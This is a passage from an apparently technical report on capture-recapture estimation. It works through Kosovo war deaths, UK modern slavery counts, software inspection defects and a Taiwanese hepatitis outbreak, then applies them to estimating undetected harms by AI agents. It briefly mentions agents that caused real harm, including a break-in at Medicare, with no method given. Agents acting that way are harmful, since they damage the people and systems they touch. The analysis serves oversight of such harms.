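Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues tested a Bayesian latent class model, which combines the counts with prior guesses about the classes, on simulated populations where a tenth of the people were easy to find and the rest hard to find. With two sources and 100,000 people, the model put the unseen share at about 29 per cent when it was 70 per cent, and its 95 per cent intervals contained the truth in only 3 per cent of simulations. With four sources and 10,000 people, its estimate was almost exactly right. Three sources, which don't meet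 the condition for identifying the model, also worked fairly well. But when the researchers added a third class, even five sources gave intervals that contained the truth only 42 per cent of the time in populations of 2,000. They had no way to predict which unidentified models would perform well.

### Deaths in the Kosovo war

Data from Kosovo show how much the choice of assumption can matter. Four sources recorded civilians killed there between 20 March and 22 June 1999. Three were sets of interviews with refugees conducted by the American Bar Association (ABA), the campaign group Human Rights Watch (HRW) and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The fourth was a set of exhumation reports for the international war crimes tribunal. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues reproduce the counts.

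| | In ABA and exhumations | In ABA only | In exhumations only | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In HRW and OSCE | 27 | 32 | 42 | 123 |
| In HRW, not OSCE | 18 | 31 | 106 | 306 |
| In OSCE, not HRW | 181 | 217 | 228 | 936 |
| In neither HRW nor OSCE | 177 | 845 | 1,131 | ? |

The 15 known cells add up to 4,400 deaths. The ABA recorded 1,528 of them, the exhumations 1,910, HRW 685 and the OSCE 1,786. We can apply the two-source formula to each pair of sources.

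| Pair | Deaths in both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| HRW and OSCE | 224 | 5,462 |
| ABA and OSCE | 457 | 5,972 |
| HRW and exhumations | 193 | 6,779 |
| OSCE and exhumations | 478 | 7,137 |
| ABA and exhumations | 403 | 7,242 |
| ABA and HRW | 108 | 9,691 |

If all four sources were independent, these totals would be close to each other. The spread, from 5,462 to 9,691, is too wide for chance alone, so at least some pairs are dependent. We can't tell from the table which pair gives the estimate closest to the truth.

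Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues chose the ABA and HRW. They argued that neither group had openly tried to include or exclude witnesses who had spoken to another project, and that both had interviewed refugees in similar places. The resulting estimate is 9,691 deaths, with an interval from 8,074 to 11,308, and it uses only the 2,105 deaths that the ABA or HRW recorded. The other two sources affect the point estimate only by preventing it from falling below the 4,400 deaths recorded overall.

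They then repeated the analysis with all four sources and the usual log-linear assumption. The formula multiplies the counts for deaths in one or three sources and divides by the counts for deaths in two or four:

(845 × 1,131 × 306 × 936 × 181 × 18 × 32 × 42) / (177 × 217 × 228 × 31 × 106 × 123 × 27)

Rounded down, the estimate is 12,541 unseen deaths, for a total of 16,941 with an interval from 5,304 to 28,579. The interval is wide partly because the formula depends heavily on the smallest counts. If 19 deaths instead of 18 had been in the ABA, HRW and exhumation records but not the OSCE's, the total would have risen by about 700. Leaving out one source at a time and using the three-source formula gives totals from 8,016 (without the ABA) to 22,301 (without HRW).

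The fitted model reproduces the 15 counts exactly under both assumptions. It also does so under a third, which sets the highest interaction to zero in a model of the probabilities instead of their logarithms. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (You, van der Laan and colleagues, 2021) describes this assumption as far better than the usual one unless there is a good reason to prefer the usual one. It implies that as many deaths are in an odd number of sources as in an even number, counting zero as even. In the Kosovo data, 3,491 deaths are in one or three sources, so the total would be 6,982. It is hard to see why killings should divide in this way. The paper also warns that the wrong choice of assumption can change the result dramatically.

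Two surveys offer a rough outside check. One estimated 12,000 deaths, with an interval from 5,500 to 18,300, and the other 8,000, with an interval from 5,800 to 10,200. Both 6,982 and 9,691 lie inside both intervals, while 16,941 lies inside only the first, so the surveys aren't enough to choose among the three.

The ABA and HRW records may not have been independent either. HRW chose where to interview inside Kosovo partly from earlier reports of abuses, so the ABA may have been more likely to record the deaths HRW recorded than other deaths. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues therefore varied ξ, the odds that the ABA recorded a death HRW had missed divided by the odds that it recorded a death HRW had also recorded. The estimated total rose from 9,691 at a ξ of 1 to 10,534 at 0.9, 11,588 at 0.8 and 12,942 at 0.7, where the interval ran from 10,636 to 15,249. ξ would have to be about 0.51 to give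 the log-linear total of 16,941.

Another analyst could reasonably have paired interviews with exhumations instead, because the two come from different sorts of work. Each of the three such pairs gives about 7,000. That would be too low if investigators tended to dig where witnesses had described killings, so the analyst would need to know how the tribunal chose its sites. Statistics alone can't decide between these pairs and the pair of ABA and HRW.

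### Should an analyst publish a total she can't justify?

The advice of Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues against publishing a total that nobody can justify rests on an argument with these steps:

1. The records show how many cases at least one source recorded, and how those cases are divided among the possible patterns of sources.
2. The total is the recorded number divided by 1 − p0, where p0 is the chance that a case is in no source.
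3. Every value of p0 between 0 and 1 is compatible with the same division of recorded cases. To find p0, the analyst needs a rule that links it to the recorded patterns, which is the identifying assumption.
4. Two rules can fit the recorded cases equally well and give arbitrarily different totals, so a good fit is no reason to prefer one.
5. The analyst therefore has to justify her rule from what she knows about the cases and how the sources collected them. No rule is right by default.
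6. If she can't justify any rule, she should not publish a total.

The steps up to the fourth are mathematics, and Binette and Steorts reach the same result. The practical dispute is over how good a justification has to be. Nobody can fully justify independence between two sources of real records, and Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues accept an argument for the ABA and HRW that they then question. They seem to require a plausible reason and a range of ξ that covers realistic errors.

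Analysts who use log-linear models can reply that setting only the highest-order term to zero is a weaker assumption than independence, because it allows every pair of sources to be dependent. The assumption also holds if any two sources are independent given the others. According to an epidemiological review cited by Binette and Steorts, it is more likely to be roughly correct than an assumption that rules out dependence between pairs.

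But a weaker assumption is useful only if someone can judge whether it is true. With three sources, an analyst can ask whether the link between two of them is equally strong among cases the third found and cases it missed. With four, she has to ask whether certain ratios of odds ratios are equal, and few people have any intuition about that. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues tried ξ from 0.5 to 2 for the four-source Kosovo model and got totals falling from 29,483 to 10,670, but could not say whether this range was realistic.

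Latent class models are attractive for a different reason: they assume that some kinds of case are harder to find, which analysts expect to be true. Giorgi Rossi, Mantovani and colleagues (2009), in *Incidence of bacterial meningitis (2001–2005) in Lazio, Italy*, linked four sources with 944 recorded cases and fitted a model with two classes, which meets the condition of two sources per class. They let a patient's characteristics affect both the class and the chance of being recorded. The model estimated 196 unrecorded cases, with an interval from 176 to 219. The estimated unrecorded share was 2.6 per cent for the three types of bacteria that laboratories had to send in for typing and 26 per cent for other causes. Log-linear models confirmed which patient characteristics made cases harder to find.

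These results are believable, and a health authority can use them to see where its records are weakest. But the narrow interval is valid only if the two-class model is true, and the analyst has no good way to know how many classes there are.

A more practical reply is that if the analyst gives no estimate, readers may treat the recorded number as the total. That amounts to assuming that p0 is zero, which is usually the least plausible assumption of all. This is a good reason to publish something, but not to publish a single total. She can instead report totals for several values of ξ, or a lower bound such as Chao's where its conditions hold.

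### Modern slavery in the United Kingdom

A public dispute in Britain concerned records that overlapped far less than those from Kosovo. In 2014 the statistician Bernard Silverman estimated that the UK had between 10,000 and 13,000 potential victims of modern slavery in 2013, and the government published the figure as part of the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015. *Modern slavery in the UK* (Bales, Hesketh and Silverman, 2015) explained the work to a general audience. The records came from local authorities, the police, the National Crime Agency, other government bodies, charities and the public.

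Binette and Steorts reproduce the counts, with the police and the National Crime Agency combined into one source. The five sources listed 2,744 different people, of whom only 221 (8 per cent) were in more than one source and seven were in three or more. The two-source formula gives very different totals depending on the pair. Local authorities and charities shared 18 people, which gives about 2,960. Charities and the public shared one person, which gives about 190,500. Local authorities and the public shared nobody, so the formula gives no answer.

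Five sources can produce 31 patterns, and 13 of them were empty in these data. The usual log-linear formula multiplies and divides by the counts for all 31. You et al. point out that it is undefined whenever a pattern is empty. An analyst has to drop terms from the model, and the estimated total then depends on which ones she drops.

Silverman (2019), in *Model fitting in Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, acknowledged that a small proportion of the possible models gave rather different answers, and that other ways of choosing a model might select one of these. He developed a Bayesian method, which he found robust and stable for the data sets he examined. Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019) challenged the original estimate in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, and Vincent, Bales and colleagues (2020) replied in *Misunderstandings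 of Multiple Systems Estimation*. According to Binette and Steorts, the two sides disagreed about whether the assumptions were sound, the procedure robust and the estimates accurate. They add that an argument among epidemiologists in 1999 had gone almost exactly the same way.

Binette and Steorts found evidence that supports the critics on robustness. One widely used program adds a pair term to the model only if the evidence for it passes a threshold the analyst chooses. The interval for the UK ran from about 10,000 to 15,000 with a threshold of 0.02, and from about 10,000 to 30,000 with a very slightly smaller one. There is no strong reason to prefer either threshold, so Binette and Steorts recommend reporting results for a range of them. The lower end hardly moved, and "at least 10,000" is easier to defend than "10,000 to 13,000". But even that lower bound depends on the untestable assumption,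 because every version of the program sets the highest term to zero.

The estimate leaves out victims who never meet the police, a charity or anyone else who might report them, just as it leaves out harms that no source can find.

Reviewers of British estimates, writing in Policing Insight, still rank the method among the best available, alongside carefully designed surveys. They judged that the 2014 estimate followed standard principles more closely than any other for the UK, but said a new one was needed because the law now covers many more offences. They argue that the alternatives are worse, which is a fair reason to use the method but doesn't make the published interval any more trustworthy.

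### Three sources of agent harms with a handful of matches

Records of agent harms would probably look more like the slavery data than the Kosovo data. We can see the effect by adding a third source to the invented example, in which the monitor records 60 harms, users report 40 and 12 are in both. Suppose an insurer that covers damage by agents records 30 harms, independently of the other two sources. It shares nine with the monitor and six with the users, and two harms are in all three sources. Each pair of sources gives an estimate of 200 harms in total.

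The log-linear formula with all three pair terms gives 224. In the next table, only the number of harms found in all three sources changes, depending on whether the analyst links more or fewer of the insurer's records to harms found by both the monitor and the users.

| Harms in all three sources | Recorded harms | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 107 | 107 |
| 1 | 106 | 164 |
| 2 | 105 | 224 |
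| 3 | 104 | 291 |

If no harm is in all three sources, the formula gives an absurd estimate of zero unseen harms. The insurer records 15 per cent of harms, so about one time in seven it would miss all 12 that the monitor and the users both record.

The insurer's records also give very little information about the dependence between the monitor and the users. Among the insurer's 30 harms, two are in both of the other sources, seven are only in the monitor's records, four are only in user reports and 17 are in neither. The odds ratio is 2 × 17 / (7 × 4), or about 1.2, which suggests independence. But its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.2 to 8, which includes both strong negative dependence and 6, the odds ratio in the referral example. Even if we ignore chance in the other counts, this range gives totals from about 120 to more than 900.

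Software that selects the model automatically would probably choose one without pair terms, because 12 matches are too few to show that any are needed. Binette and Steorts saw this effect in data on slavery in New Orleans, where only 12 of the 185 recorded victims were in more than one source. Several quite different models gave estimates close to those of the independence model. Binette and Steorts explain that the models default to independence when there is too little overlap to estimate the links between sources. Agreement between models on such data is therefore not evidence that the sources are independent.

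A log-linear pair term also treats the link between two sources as symmetrical, but a developer may report harms to a regulator that never reports any back. *A continuous-time Markov chain framework for population size estimation from multi-list data* (2026) presents a model that allows for one-way links, and for sources that stop a case from entering any other source, as a quick refund might stop a complaint. This model could suit agent harms better, but its extra terms would still have to be estimated from the same few matches.

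For agent harms, the approach that Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues took to the Kosovo data is therefore more promising than a large model. After merging sources that copy from each other, the analyst would choose the two she has most reason to think are independent, describe how each finds harms, and report the total for several values of ξ. A third source would help mainly by showing harms that the chosen pair had missed. In the example, 17 of the insurer's 30 harms were in neither the monitor's records nor the user reports, which is direct evidence that the pair misses many harms. If she cannot defend the independence of any pair, she should publish the number of recorded harms as a minimum and give no estimate of the total.

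## Estimates tested against known totals

Different assumptions can fit the same records and give different totals, so an analyst can test an estimate only where the true total is known from another source. Two surveys gave a rough check on estimates of the killings in Kosovo, but nothing comparable exists for agent harms. Software engineers can give inspectors a document with known defects, estimate the number of defects from the inspectors' reports, and compare the estimate with the true number. Epidemiologists occasionally get a similar chance when a health authority later tests everyone who could have caught a disease.

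### Inspectors as sources

In a software inspection, several people look for defects in a program or design document before anyone builds on it, usually reading it alone before they meet. Each inspector is a source, the defects are the population, and a defect that two inspectors report is part of the overlap. The population is closed because everyone reads the same text. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a review which found that inspections catch only 57 per cent of defects on average. If an estimate suggests that many defects remain, the manager can order a second inspection.

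Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, trace the idea to 1972, when Harlan Mills proposed planting artificial defects in a program. In 1973 S. L. Basin used two testers instead and treated the first tester's finds as the marked fish. In the early 1990s Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs, a telephone company's research centre, applied the method to inspections of software designs. They didn't know how many defects the designs contained, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors thought so, but this was a weak test, because if they had all missed the same difficult defects, a low estimate would have seemed plausible to them too.

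Vander Wiel and Votta (1993) used computer simulation, in which the programmer sets the true number of defects. A model that treated all defects as equally easy to find usually gave totals that were too low, but it did better than one that allowed for differences. Sorting the defects into groups of similar difficulty improved its estimates. Two years later, Wohlin and colleagues asked people to read a text with 38 planted spelling and grammar errors, and the simple estimate was again too low. Separating the errors that over 40 per cent of readers had found from the rest improved the estimate, but it remained too low. It became too high when they instead separated the errors that only one reader had found.

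### Eight documents with known defects

Briand and colleagues used data from two experiments in 1994 and 1995 at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Software professionals there read requirements documents, which describe what a program should do. Two documents, written for teaching, described a cash machine (29 defects) and a parking garage (27 defects). The other two were real NASA documents describing ground support software for satellites, with 15 defects each, except that one had 18 in the first experiment. The experimenters changed a few sentences between experiments, so Briand and colleagues counted the four documents as eight. Six to eight people read each one, working alone and without a prescribed technique.

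The defects in the teaching documents were mistakes the writers had made, and those in the NASA documents were found later in development. The experimenters put them all back before the inspections. The known totals could be slightly low, because they would leave out any NASA defect that nobody ever noticed. One defect could show up in several places, so two people read the inspectors' reports and merged those that described the same defect.

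To get more tests from this small group of inspectors, the researchers formed every possible team of two or more from the people who had read each document. Six readers make 15 pairs, for example, and the eight documents together gave 139 pairs and 211 teams of three. For each team, the researchers estimated the number of defects and calculated the relative error, which is the estimate minus the true number, divided by the true number. Because the same person belongs to many teams, the teams are not independent, so the researchers used the eight documents as their sample when they tested whether one method was better than another.

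### Four models and the jackknife

Briand and colleagues compared methods based on four models that biologists developed for trapping animals. The models differ in what they allow to vary.

| Model | Can defects differ in difficulty? | Can inspectors differ in skill? |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | No | No |
| Mt | No | Yes |
| Mh | Yes | No |
| Mth | Yes | Yes |

In Mth, t stands for time, because an animal may be easier to trap on a fine day than on a wet one, and h stands for heterogeneity. The chance that an inspector finds a defect is one number for the inspector multiplied by another for the defect. A better inspector is therefore better at finding every kind of defect, so the model cannot represent two specialists who each find defects the other misses.

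A model is a set of assumptions, so an analyst also needs a formula to estimate the total from the counts. For M0 and Mt, the researchers used maximum likelihood, which means choosing the total that makes the observed counts most probable. With two inspectors, this gives the Lincoln-Petersen formula for Mt. For Mt, Mh and Mth, they also tested formulas by Anne Chao.

The usual formula for Mh is the jackknife, which Burnham and Overton published in 1978. Suppose k inspectors together found D different defects, and only one inspector found each of f1 of them. If one inspector had stayed at home, the team would have lost the defects that only that person found, which is f1 / k on average. The jackknife assumes that the number of defects a team misses is inversely proportional to the size of the team. If k inspectors miss c / k defects, then k − 1 inspectors miss c / (k − 1). The difference between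 these two numbers is c / (k × (k − 1)), and it must equal f1 / k, so c = (k − 1) × f1. The estimated total is then

N = D + f1 × (k − 1) / k

If four inspectors find 18 defects, eight of them found by only one inspector each, the estimate is 18 + 8 × 3/4 = 24. Burnham and Overton also derived versions that use the number of defects found by exactly two inspectors, exactly three, and so on, and a test for choosing among the versions.

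With two inspectors, the jackknife estimate is D + f1 / 2, where D is the number of defects found and f1 is the number found by only one inspector. This can never be more than one and a half times D, so the estimate must be too low if the pair has found less than two thirds of the defects. In the invented example of agent harms, the monitor and the users together recorded 88 harms, 76 of which appeared in only one of the two sources. The jackknife gives an estimate of 126, and the Lincoln-Petersen formula gives 200.

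### How far off the estimates were

Most estimates were too low. The table shows the median relative error over all the teams for three of the methods.

| Method | Two inspectors | Three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| M0, maximum likelihood | −36% | −28% |
| Mt, maximum likelihood | −45% | −34% |
| Mh, jackknife | −52% | −28% |

The cash machine document contained 29 defects, so an error of −45 per cent means an estimate of about 16. The inspectors worked separately and did not pass defects to each other, but some defects were easier to notice than others, which increases the overlap between inspectors' findings. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 45 per cent too low when that overlap is about 1.8 times what it would be if the findings were independent.

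Briand and colleagues were surprised that M0, the crudest model, did best with two inspectors. A possible explanation is that M0 tends to give higher estimates. For two sources, the M0 estimate is about (n1 + n2)² / (4 × m), which is never smaller than the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, n1 × n2 / m. In the invented example, it is 208 instead of 200. When most estimates are too low, a formula that gives slightly larger numbers will usually look better, even if its assumptions are worse.

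The figures for two inspectors also leave out 27 of the 139 pairs. The inspectors in those pairs had no defect in common, so the Lincoln-Petersen formula gave no estimate. The formula tends to give higher estimates when inspectors share fewer defects. If these pairs were counted as very high estimates, the typical error would be less negative.

The researchers had decided beforehand that a typical error of more than 20 per cent in either direction was too large to be useful. They judged that no method was good enough for fewer than four inspectors, both by that standard and because a few methods with small typical errors sometimes gave totals that were far too high. With three inspectors, the worst estimate was 15 times the true number.

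With four or more inspectors, the formulas that allow for differences between defects had a typical error of 5 to 16 per cent. The researchers compared the models by averaging the absolute value of each document's median error over the eight documents. With five inspectors, the average was 27 per cent for M0, 23 per cent for Mt, 15 or 16 per cent for the two Mh formulas and 14 per cent for Mth. Allowing for differences between defects reduced the error much more than allowing for differences between inspectors. The researchers recommended the jackknife because Mth was not significantly better and occasionally gave totals that were far too high. They suspect that differences in skill mattered little because all the inspectors were experienced professionals, and they expect them to matter more in mixed groups.

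The number of defects affected accuracy less than the number of inspectors did. When the researchers drew random subsets of the defects to imitate documents with 6 to 24 defects, accuracy improved noticeably up to 12 defects but only slightly after that. With four inspectors and fewer than 12 defects, Chao's formula for Mh gave no answer in a fifth of the cases, because no defect had been reported by exactly two people, while the jackknife failed in 1 per cent.

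An inspector's guess may be as good as any of these formulas. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which inspectors guessed what share of the defects they had found, and their median error was zero. Inspectors can learn to make such guesses because later testing shows them what they missed, but people who monitor AI agents get far less such feedback.

### Why a correction factor failed

Briand and colleagues tried to correct for the usual underestimation by dividing each estimate by one plus the median relative error from earlier inspections. For the jackknife with two inspectors, the median error of −52 per cent means multiplying by about 2.1. They corrected the estimate for each document using a factor calculated from all the other documents.

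Across all the documents, the corrected estimates had a median error close to zero, and with three inspectors, over half of those from M0 and the jackknife were within 20 per cent of the truth. But the correction failed for single documents. Suppose three documents have 28 defects each and the uncorrected estimates are 8, 14 and 24. Multiplying by 2.1 gives about 17, 29 and 50, so only the middle estimate ends up close to the truth. The factor also magnifies the chance variation between teams. For the jackknife with two inspectors, it multiplied the variance of the relative error by 3.7 on average.

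The same correction would be risky for agent harms. In the earlier example of conspicuous and quiet harms, the true total in the first year was 1,000 and the estimate was 308. An analyst who learned the true total would therefore multiply later estimates by 3.2. After the developer blocked all the conspicuous harms, the estimate was 800, which was correct, but her correction would raise it to about 2,600.

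Another approach avoids assumptions about capture probabilities and fits a curve to the reports. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method* (Briand, El Emam and Freimut, 1998) describes one such method, by Wohlin and Runeson. The analyst lists the defects in order of how many inspectors found them, draws a falling exponential curve through those numbers, and takes the point where the curve drops below one half as the total. In one NASA inspection, the team found 13 of 15 defects, and at least two people had found each of the 13, so the curve fell too slowly and gave a total of about 28. Briand and colleagues allowed a straight line as an alternative and used the data to choose between the curve method and the jackknife. This kept the accuracy of the jackknife and removed the extreme errors, which matter because a manager who does not know the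 true number can't tell whether a particular estimate is one of them.

### Two inspectors, and defects nobody planted

Many inspections use only two inspectors, just as most analysts have only two sources. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated two-person inspections in 48 settings that varied in how difficult the defects were, how many of them were difficult and how skilled the inspectors were. They checked how close the estimates came to the true totals and whether they led to the right decision about a second inspection.

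An estimate can be poor and still lead to the right decision. Suppose a company reinspects a document if the first inspection found less than 70 per cent of its defects. The inspectors find 12 of 30 defects, and the estimated total is 18. The estimate is 40 per cent too low, but it implies that they found 67 per cent of the defects, so the company correctly orders a second inspection. If they had found 15 defects and the estimate had been 20, they would seem to have found 75 per cent instead of half, and the company would wrongly skip the second inspection.

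Chapman's formula did best in the simulation. According to the published version by El Emam and Laitenberger, it always gives an estimate, works well when its assumptions hold, and leads to better decisions than never inspecting a document twice. Never inspecting twice is a low standard for comparison, although they report that few companies had any procedure for ordering a second inspection. The simulation also did not test the dependence that arises when inspectors share their findings.

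*Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects* (Walia and Carver, 2008) tested the models on requirements documents that students had written for a real project and inspected twice. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two. As in the NASA data, models that allowed for differences in both defects and inspectors were not significantly better than models that allowed for only one. Walia and Carver concluded that the estimates were useful for deciding whether to inspect again. Using natural defects makes the test more realistic than using reinserted ones, but less certain, because nobody can be sure that every natural defect was found.

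The change from too low to too high shows that not every estimate can be treated as a minimum. Runeson and Wohlin found something similar in 1998 with inspections of C programs, where the Mt estimate was consistently too high. They attributed this to inspectors having already found nearly all the defects, which would leave little room for an estimate to be too low.

### Hepatitis A at a college in Taiwan

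In May 1995 health authorities learned of a suspected hepatitis A outbreak at a junior college of about 6,000 students in Tamshui, northern Taiwan. *An Investigation of Risk Factors in a Hepatitis A Outbreak* (D. Y. Chao, Shao and colleagues, 1997) reports that investigators noticed many unreported cases on their first visits. Their blood samples and questionnaires, along with hospital records, provided three lists of cases. *The applications of capture-recapture models to epidemiological data* (2001), a tutorial by Anne Chao and colleagues, uses these lists as one of its examples.

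The blood tests identified 135 infected students, the hospital records 122 and the questionnaires 126. Together they contained 271 different students.

| | In questionnaires | Not in questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| In blood tests and hospital records | 28 | 21 |
| In blood tests, not in hospital records | 17 | 69 |
| In hospital records, not in blood tests | 18 | 55 |
| In neither | 63 | ? |

The authorities later tested the blood of all the students and found that about 545 had been infected, according to Bailly, Daurès and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity*. The three lists had therefore missed about half of the cases. The next table compares the estimates with that total.

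| Method | Estimated total | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records and questionnaires | 334 | −39% |
| Blood tests and hospital records | 336 | −38% |
| Blood tests and questionnaires | 378 | −31% |
| Sample coverage, three lists | 508 | −7% |
| Bayesian average of Mt, Mh and Mth | 515 | −6% |
| Log-linear model, three lists | about 1,300 | +139% |

All the two-source estimates are much too low. For blood tests and hospital records, Chapman's interval runs from 277 to 390, far below the true total. Because the total is known, we can also calculate ξ, the measure of dependence in the sensitivity formula. It is 0.38 for blood tests and hospital records, 0.39 for hospital records and questionnaires, and 0.49 for blood tests and questionnaires. All three pairs were positively dependent, probably because students with obvious symptoms were more likely to be on every list.

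Blood tests and questionnaires were the least dependent pair of lists, though an analyst who knew how the lists were compiled might have expected them to be the most dependent. Many students filled in the questionnaire when they came for protective injections, and some of the blood samples came from students who had come for the same injections, so one visit could put a student on both lists. The differences between pairs are small, and the lists may contain errors because the investigators classified half of the questionnaire cases by symptoms alone. Still, a plausible account of how two sources work is not enough to determine how strongly they depend on each other.

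The log-linear model with all three pair terms failed in the opposite direction. It assumes that the link between blood tests and hospital records was equally strong among students in the questionnaires and among the rest, which the data can't check. In the questionnaires, the odds ratio is 28 × 63 / (17 × 18), or about 5.8. Using this ratio for the other students gives about 1,040 unseen cases and a total of about 1,310. But if 545 students were infected, the lists missed 274, and the odds ratio outside the questionnaires was 21 × 274 / (69 × 55), or about 1.5, roughly a quarter of what the model assumed.

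The sample coverage method came much closer. *Population size estimation for capture-recapture models with applications to epidemiological data* (Tsay and Chao, 2001) describes sample coverage as a measure of how much the lists overlap. On average, 49 per cent of the students on a list were on no other list, so the coverage is 51 per cent. Any two lists together contain 209 students on average, and dividing this by the coverage gives 407. Tsay and Chao then use 407 as a provisional total to estimate how strongly the lists in each pair depend on each other, which raises the total to 460. Repeating this step with 460 gives 508, the published estimate, with an interval from 442 to 600.

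Another round of the calculation gives 551, and repeating it until the number stops changing gives about 970, so how close 508 is to 545 depends partly on where the calculation stops. Tsay and Chao propose estimating the total only when there is enough overlap, and 508 comes from a version deliberately shortened for lists like these. Bailly and colleagues' own estimate of 515, with an interval from 466 to 568, is an average over the Mt, Mh and Mth models, weighted by how well each fits. They knew the true total when they published this estimate, so neither result is as convincing as a correct forecast would have been.

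### What carries over to agent harms

The NASA inspectors all read every page that contained a defect, so each had some chance of finding every defect. With AI agents, a developer's monitor covers only the logs of that developer's own agents, a victim sees only its own systems, and a journalist sees only what somebody chooses to disclose. For many harms, at least one of these sources will have no chance of finding them.

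The inspectors were also similar people doing the same job, which suits the jackknife, because its formula doesn't depend on which inspector found what. Suppose a monitor records 200 of 1,000 equally catchable harms and the press independently records 10, two of which the monitor also has. The Lincoln-Petersen formula gives the correct total of 1,000, but the jackknife gives 208 + 206 / 2, or 311. The jackknife, which Briand and colleagues recommended, would therefore be a poor choice for sources this unequal, even if they were independent. The Mth model allows some sources to catch more harms than others, but it doesn't allow sources to specialise in different kinds of harm.

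The inspectors also did not pass on their findings, whereas OpenAI passed on what it had found about the Medicare break-in. Such referrals would push an estimate lower still, and the typical error with two NASA inspectors was already −45 per cent without them. It would be difficult to find four sources of data on agent harms that work as separately as the inspectors did.

The tests give an analyst some idea of what values of ξ to try. If the monitor and the users in the invented example depended on each other as strongly as the Taiwanese lists did, with ξ between 0.38 and 0.49, the total would be between about 317 and 383 instead of 200. But this range of ξ comes from only one outbreak, which is little evidence. The Taiwanese lists also held half of the cases, while sources of agent harms may hold a much smaller share, which leaves more room for error.

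The closest equivalent of a software inspection would be several people separately reading the same transcripts of agent runs and marking the harms they find. The NASA results suggest that with four or more readers, the jackknife might typically come within about 5 to 16 per cent of the number of harms visible in those transcripts. The estimate would miss harms that left no trace there. Ten runs of one language model would not be a good substitute for the readers, because an estimate made that way failed in the PROBE study of software bugs.

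## What present records of agent incidents would support

Most analysts estimating the harms done by AI agents would have to use public records. The most detailed of these is probably Enkrypt AI's Agent Incident Registry, a catalogue of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Its curators reported how many duplicates they merged, and an analyst might be tempted to treat the duplicates as an overlap and estimate a total from them.

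### What the registry contains

*The Agent Incident Registry* describes a search of 17 channels, including other incident databases, security advisories, disclosures by companies and researchers, academic demonstrations, press reports and court records. The search produced 602 candidates. A curator merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. In 184 of these, a real party suffered a consequence.

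| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt seen in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability that someone disclosed | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

The agent itself acted in 124 of the 184. In another 29 the AI system was the target, and in the other 31 a person acted on what the system had produced. Of the 124, 43 involved self-driving cars and other machines that don't use generative models, which leaves 81 harms by the kind of agent that runs code and sends messages.

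An analyst can use 81 as a minimum, with some reservations. Whether the agent acted is debatable in 24 of the 124 cases, and leaving those out reduces the total to 100. The researchers disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, which could have influenced what they collected. The catalogue closed in early September, so it doesn't include the Medicare break-in, which became public later that month.

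### The tempting calculation

Chao's lower bound on the number of unseen events requires only the number of events found once and the number found twice. The paper gives neither, but both follow from its published totals if every duplicate formed a pair. In that case, 115 records came from two candidates each and the other 372 from one, which accounts for all 602 candidates. The formula then gives 372² / (2 × 115), or about 602 unseen events (the match with the number of candidates is a coincidence). Adding the 487 recorded events gives a total of 1,089.

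The duplicates could also have clustered on a few well-known events. If 55 records had one duplicate each and 20 had three each, there would still be 115 duplicates, but the estimated total would be 2,030.

| Arrangement of the 115 duplicates | Found once | Found twice | Estimated unseen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 records with one each | 372 | 115 | 602 | 1,089 |
| 55 records with one, 20 with three | 412 | 55 | 1,543 | 2,030 |
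| 15 records with one, 50 with two | 422 | 15 | 5,936 | 6,423 |

The first row shows the smallest total the formula can give, because it has the most events found twice and the fewest found once. All three rows are illustrative arithmetic, not estimates of agent incidents.

Chao's formula can work on a single register if the same unit can enter it more than once. Karsdorp, Kestemont and de Koster, in *Beyond the Register*, applied a version of it to the arrest register of a Brussels prison for 1879 and 1880, to estimate how many offenders the police never arrested. The police can arrest an offender again for a different offence, but a harm happens only once. A second candidate for the same harm in the registry means that somebody else described it, perhaps after reading the first description.

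### Why duplicates can't reveal the undisclosed events

The researchers themselves reject this calculation. They write that the channels overlap and were not a random sample, so duplicates cannot be used to estimate how many events nobody disclosed or found.

Capture-recapture can tolerate one skewed source, but here all 17 channels are skewed in similar ways. The researchers searched in English, and every record needed a source they could retrieve and quote. A harm that a company kept to itself could not enter any channel, so even a perfect calculation would estimate only the number of disclosed events.

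The total also depends on the rule about evidence. The researchers set aside 52 leads because they couldn't retrieve a supporting source. If all 52 were real events that one channel had found, the total in the first row would rise from 1,089 to 1,321.

The channels also overlap by design. They include both the press and the incident databases that take their cases from the press, so one newspaper story can produce two candidates. Some channels cover a type of publisher, such as companies, and others cover a type of product, such as coding agents, so a company's report about its own coding agent could belong to two channels.

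The researchers looked for duplicates by comparing identifiers, sources, quotations, companies, dates and titles. Shared quotations and similar titles are good clues when one report copies another, but weaker when two people discovered the same event separately, which is the kind of match capture-recapture needs. If the curator missed ten such pairs, the estimate of 1,089 would fall to 973.

Mixing harms with demonstrations causes a larger error. Suppose the duplicates form 115 pairs, as in the first row. If all the pairs concern realised harms, 69 of the 184 harms appear once and 115 appear twice, and the formula estimates 205 harms in total. If only ten pairs do, 174 harms appear once and ten appear twice, and the estimate is 1,698. The estimate for all records is 1,089 in both cases.

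Researchers who publish many demonstrations can also inflate the estimated total. One security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative system acted, and none of the 75 involved realised harm. If each appears only once among the candidates, removing them lowers the estimate from 1,089 to 796. The estimate is also unreliable as a minimum, because a harm's chance of being found surely differs between court records and academic papers.

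### What the registry's files might allow

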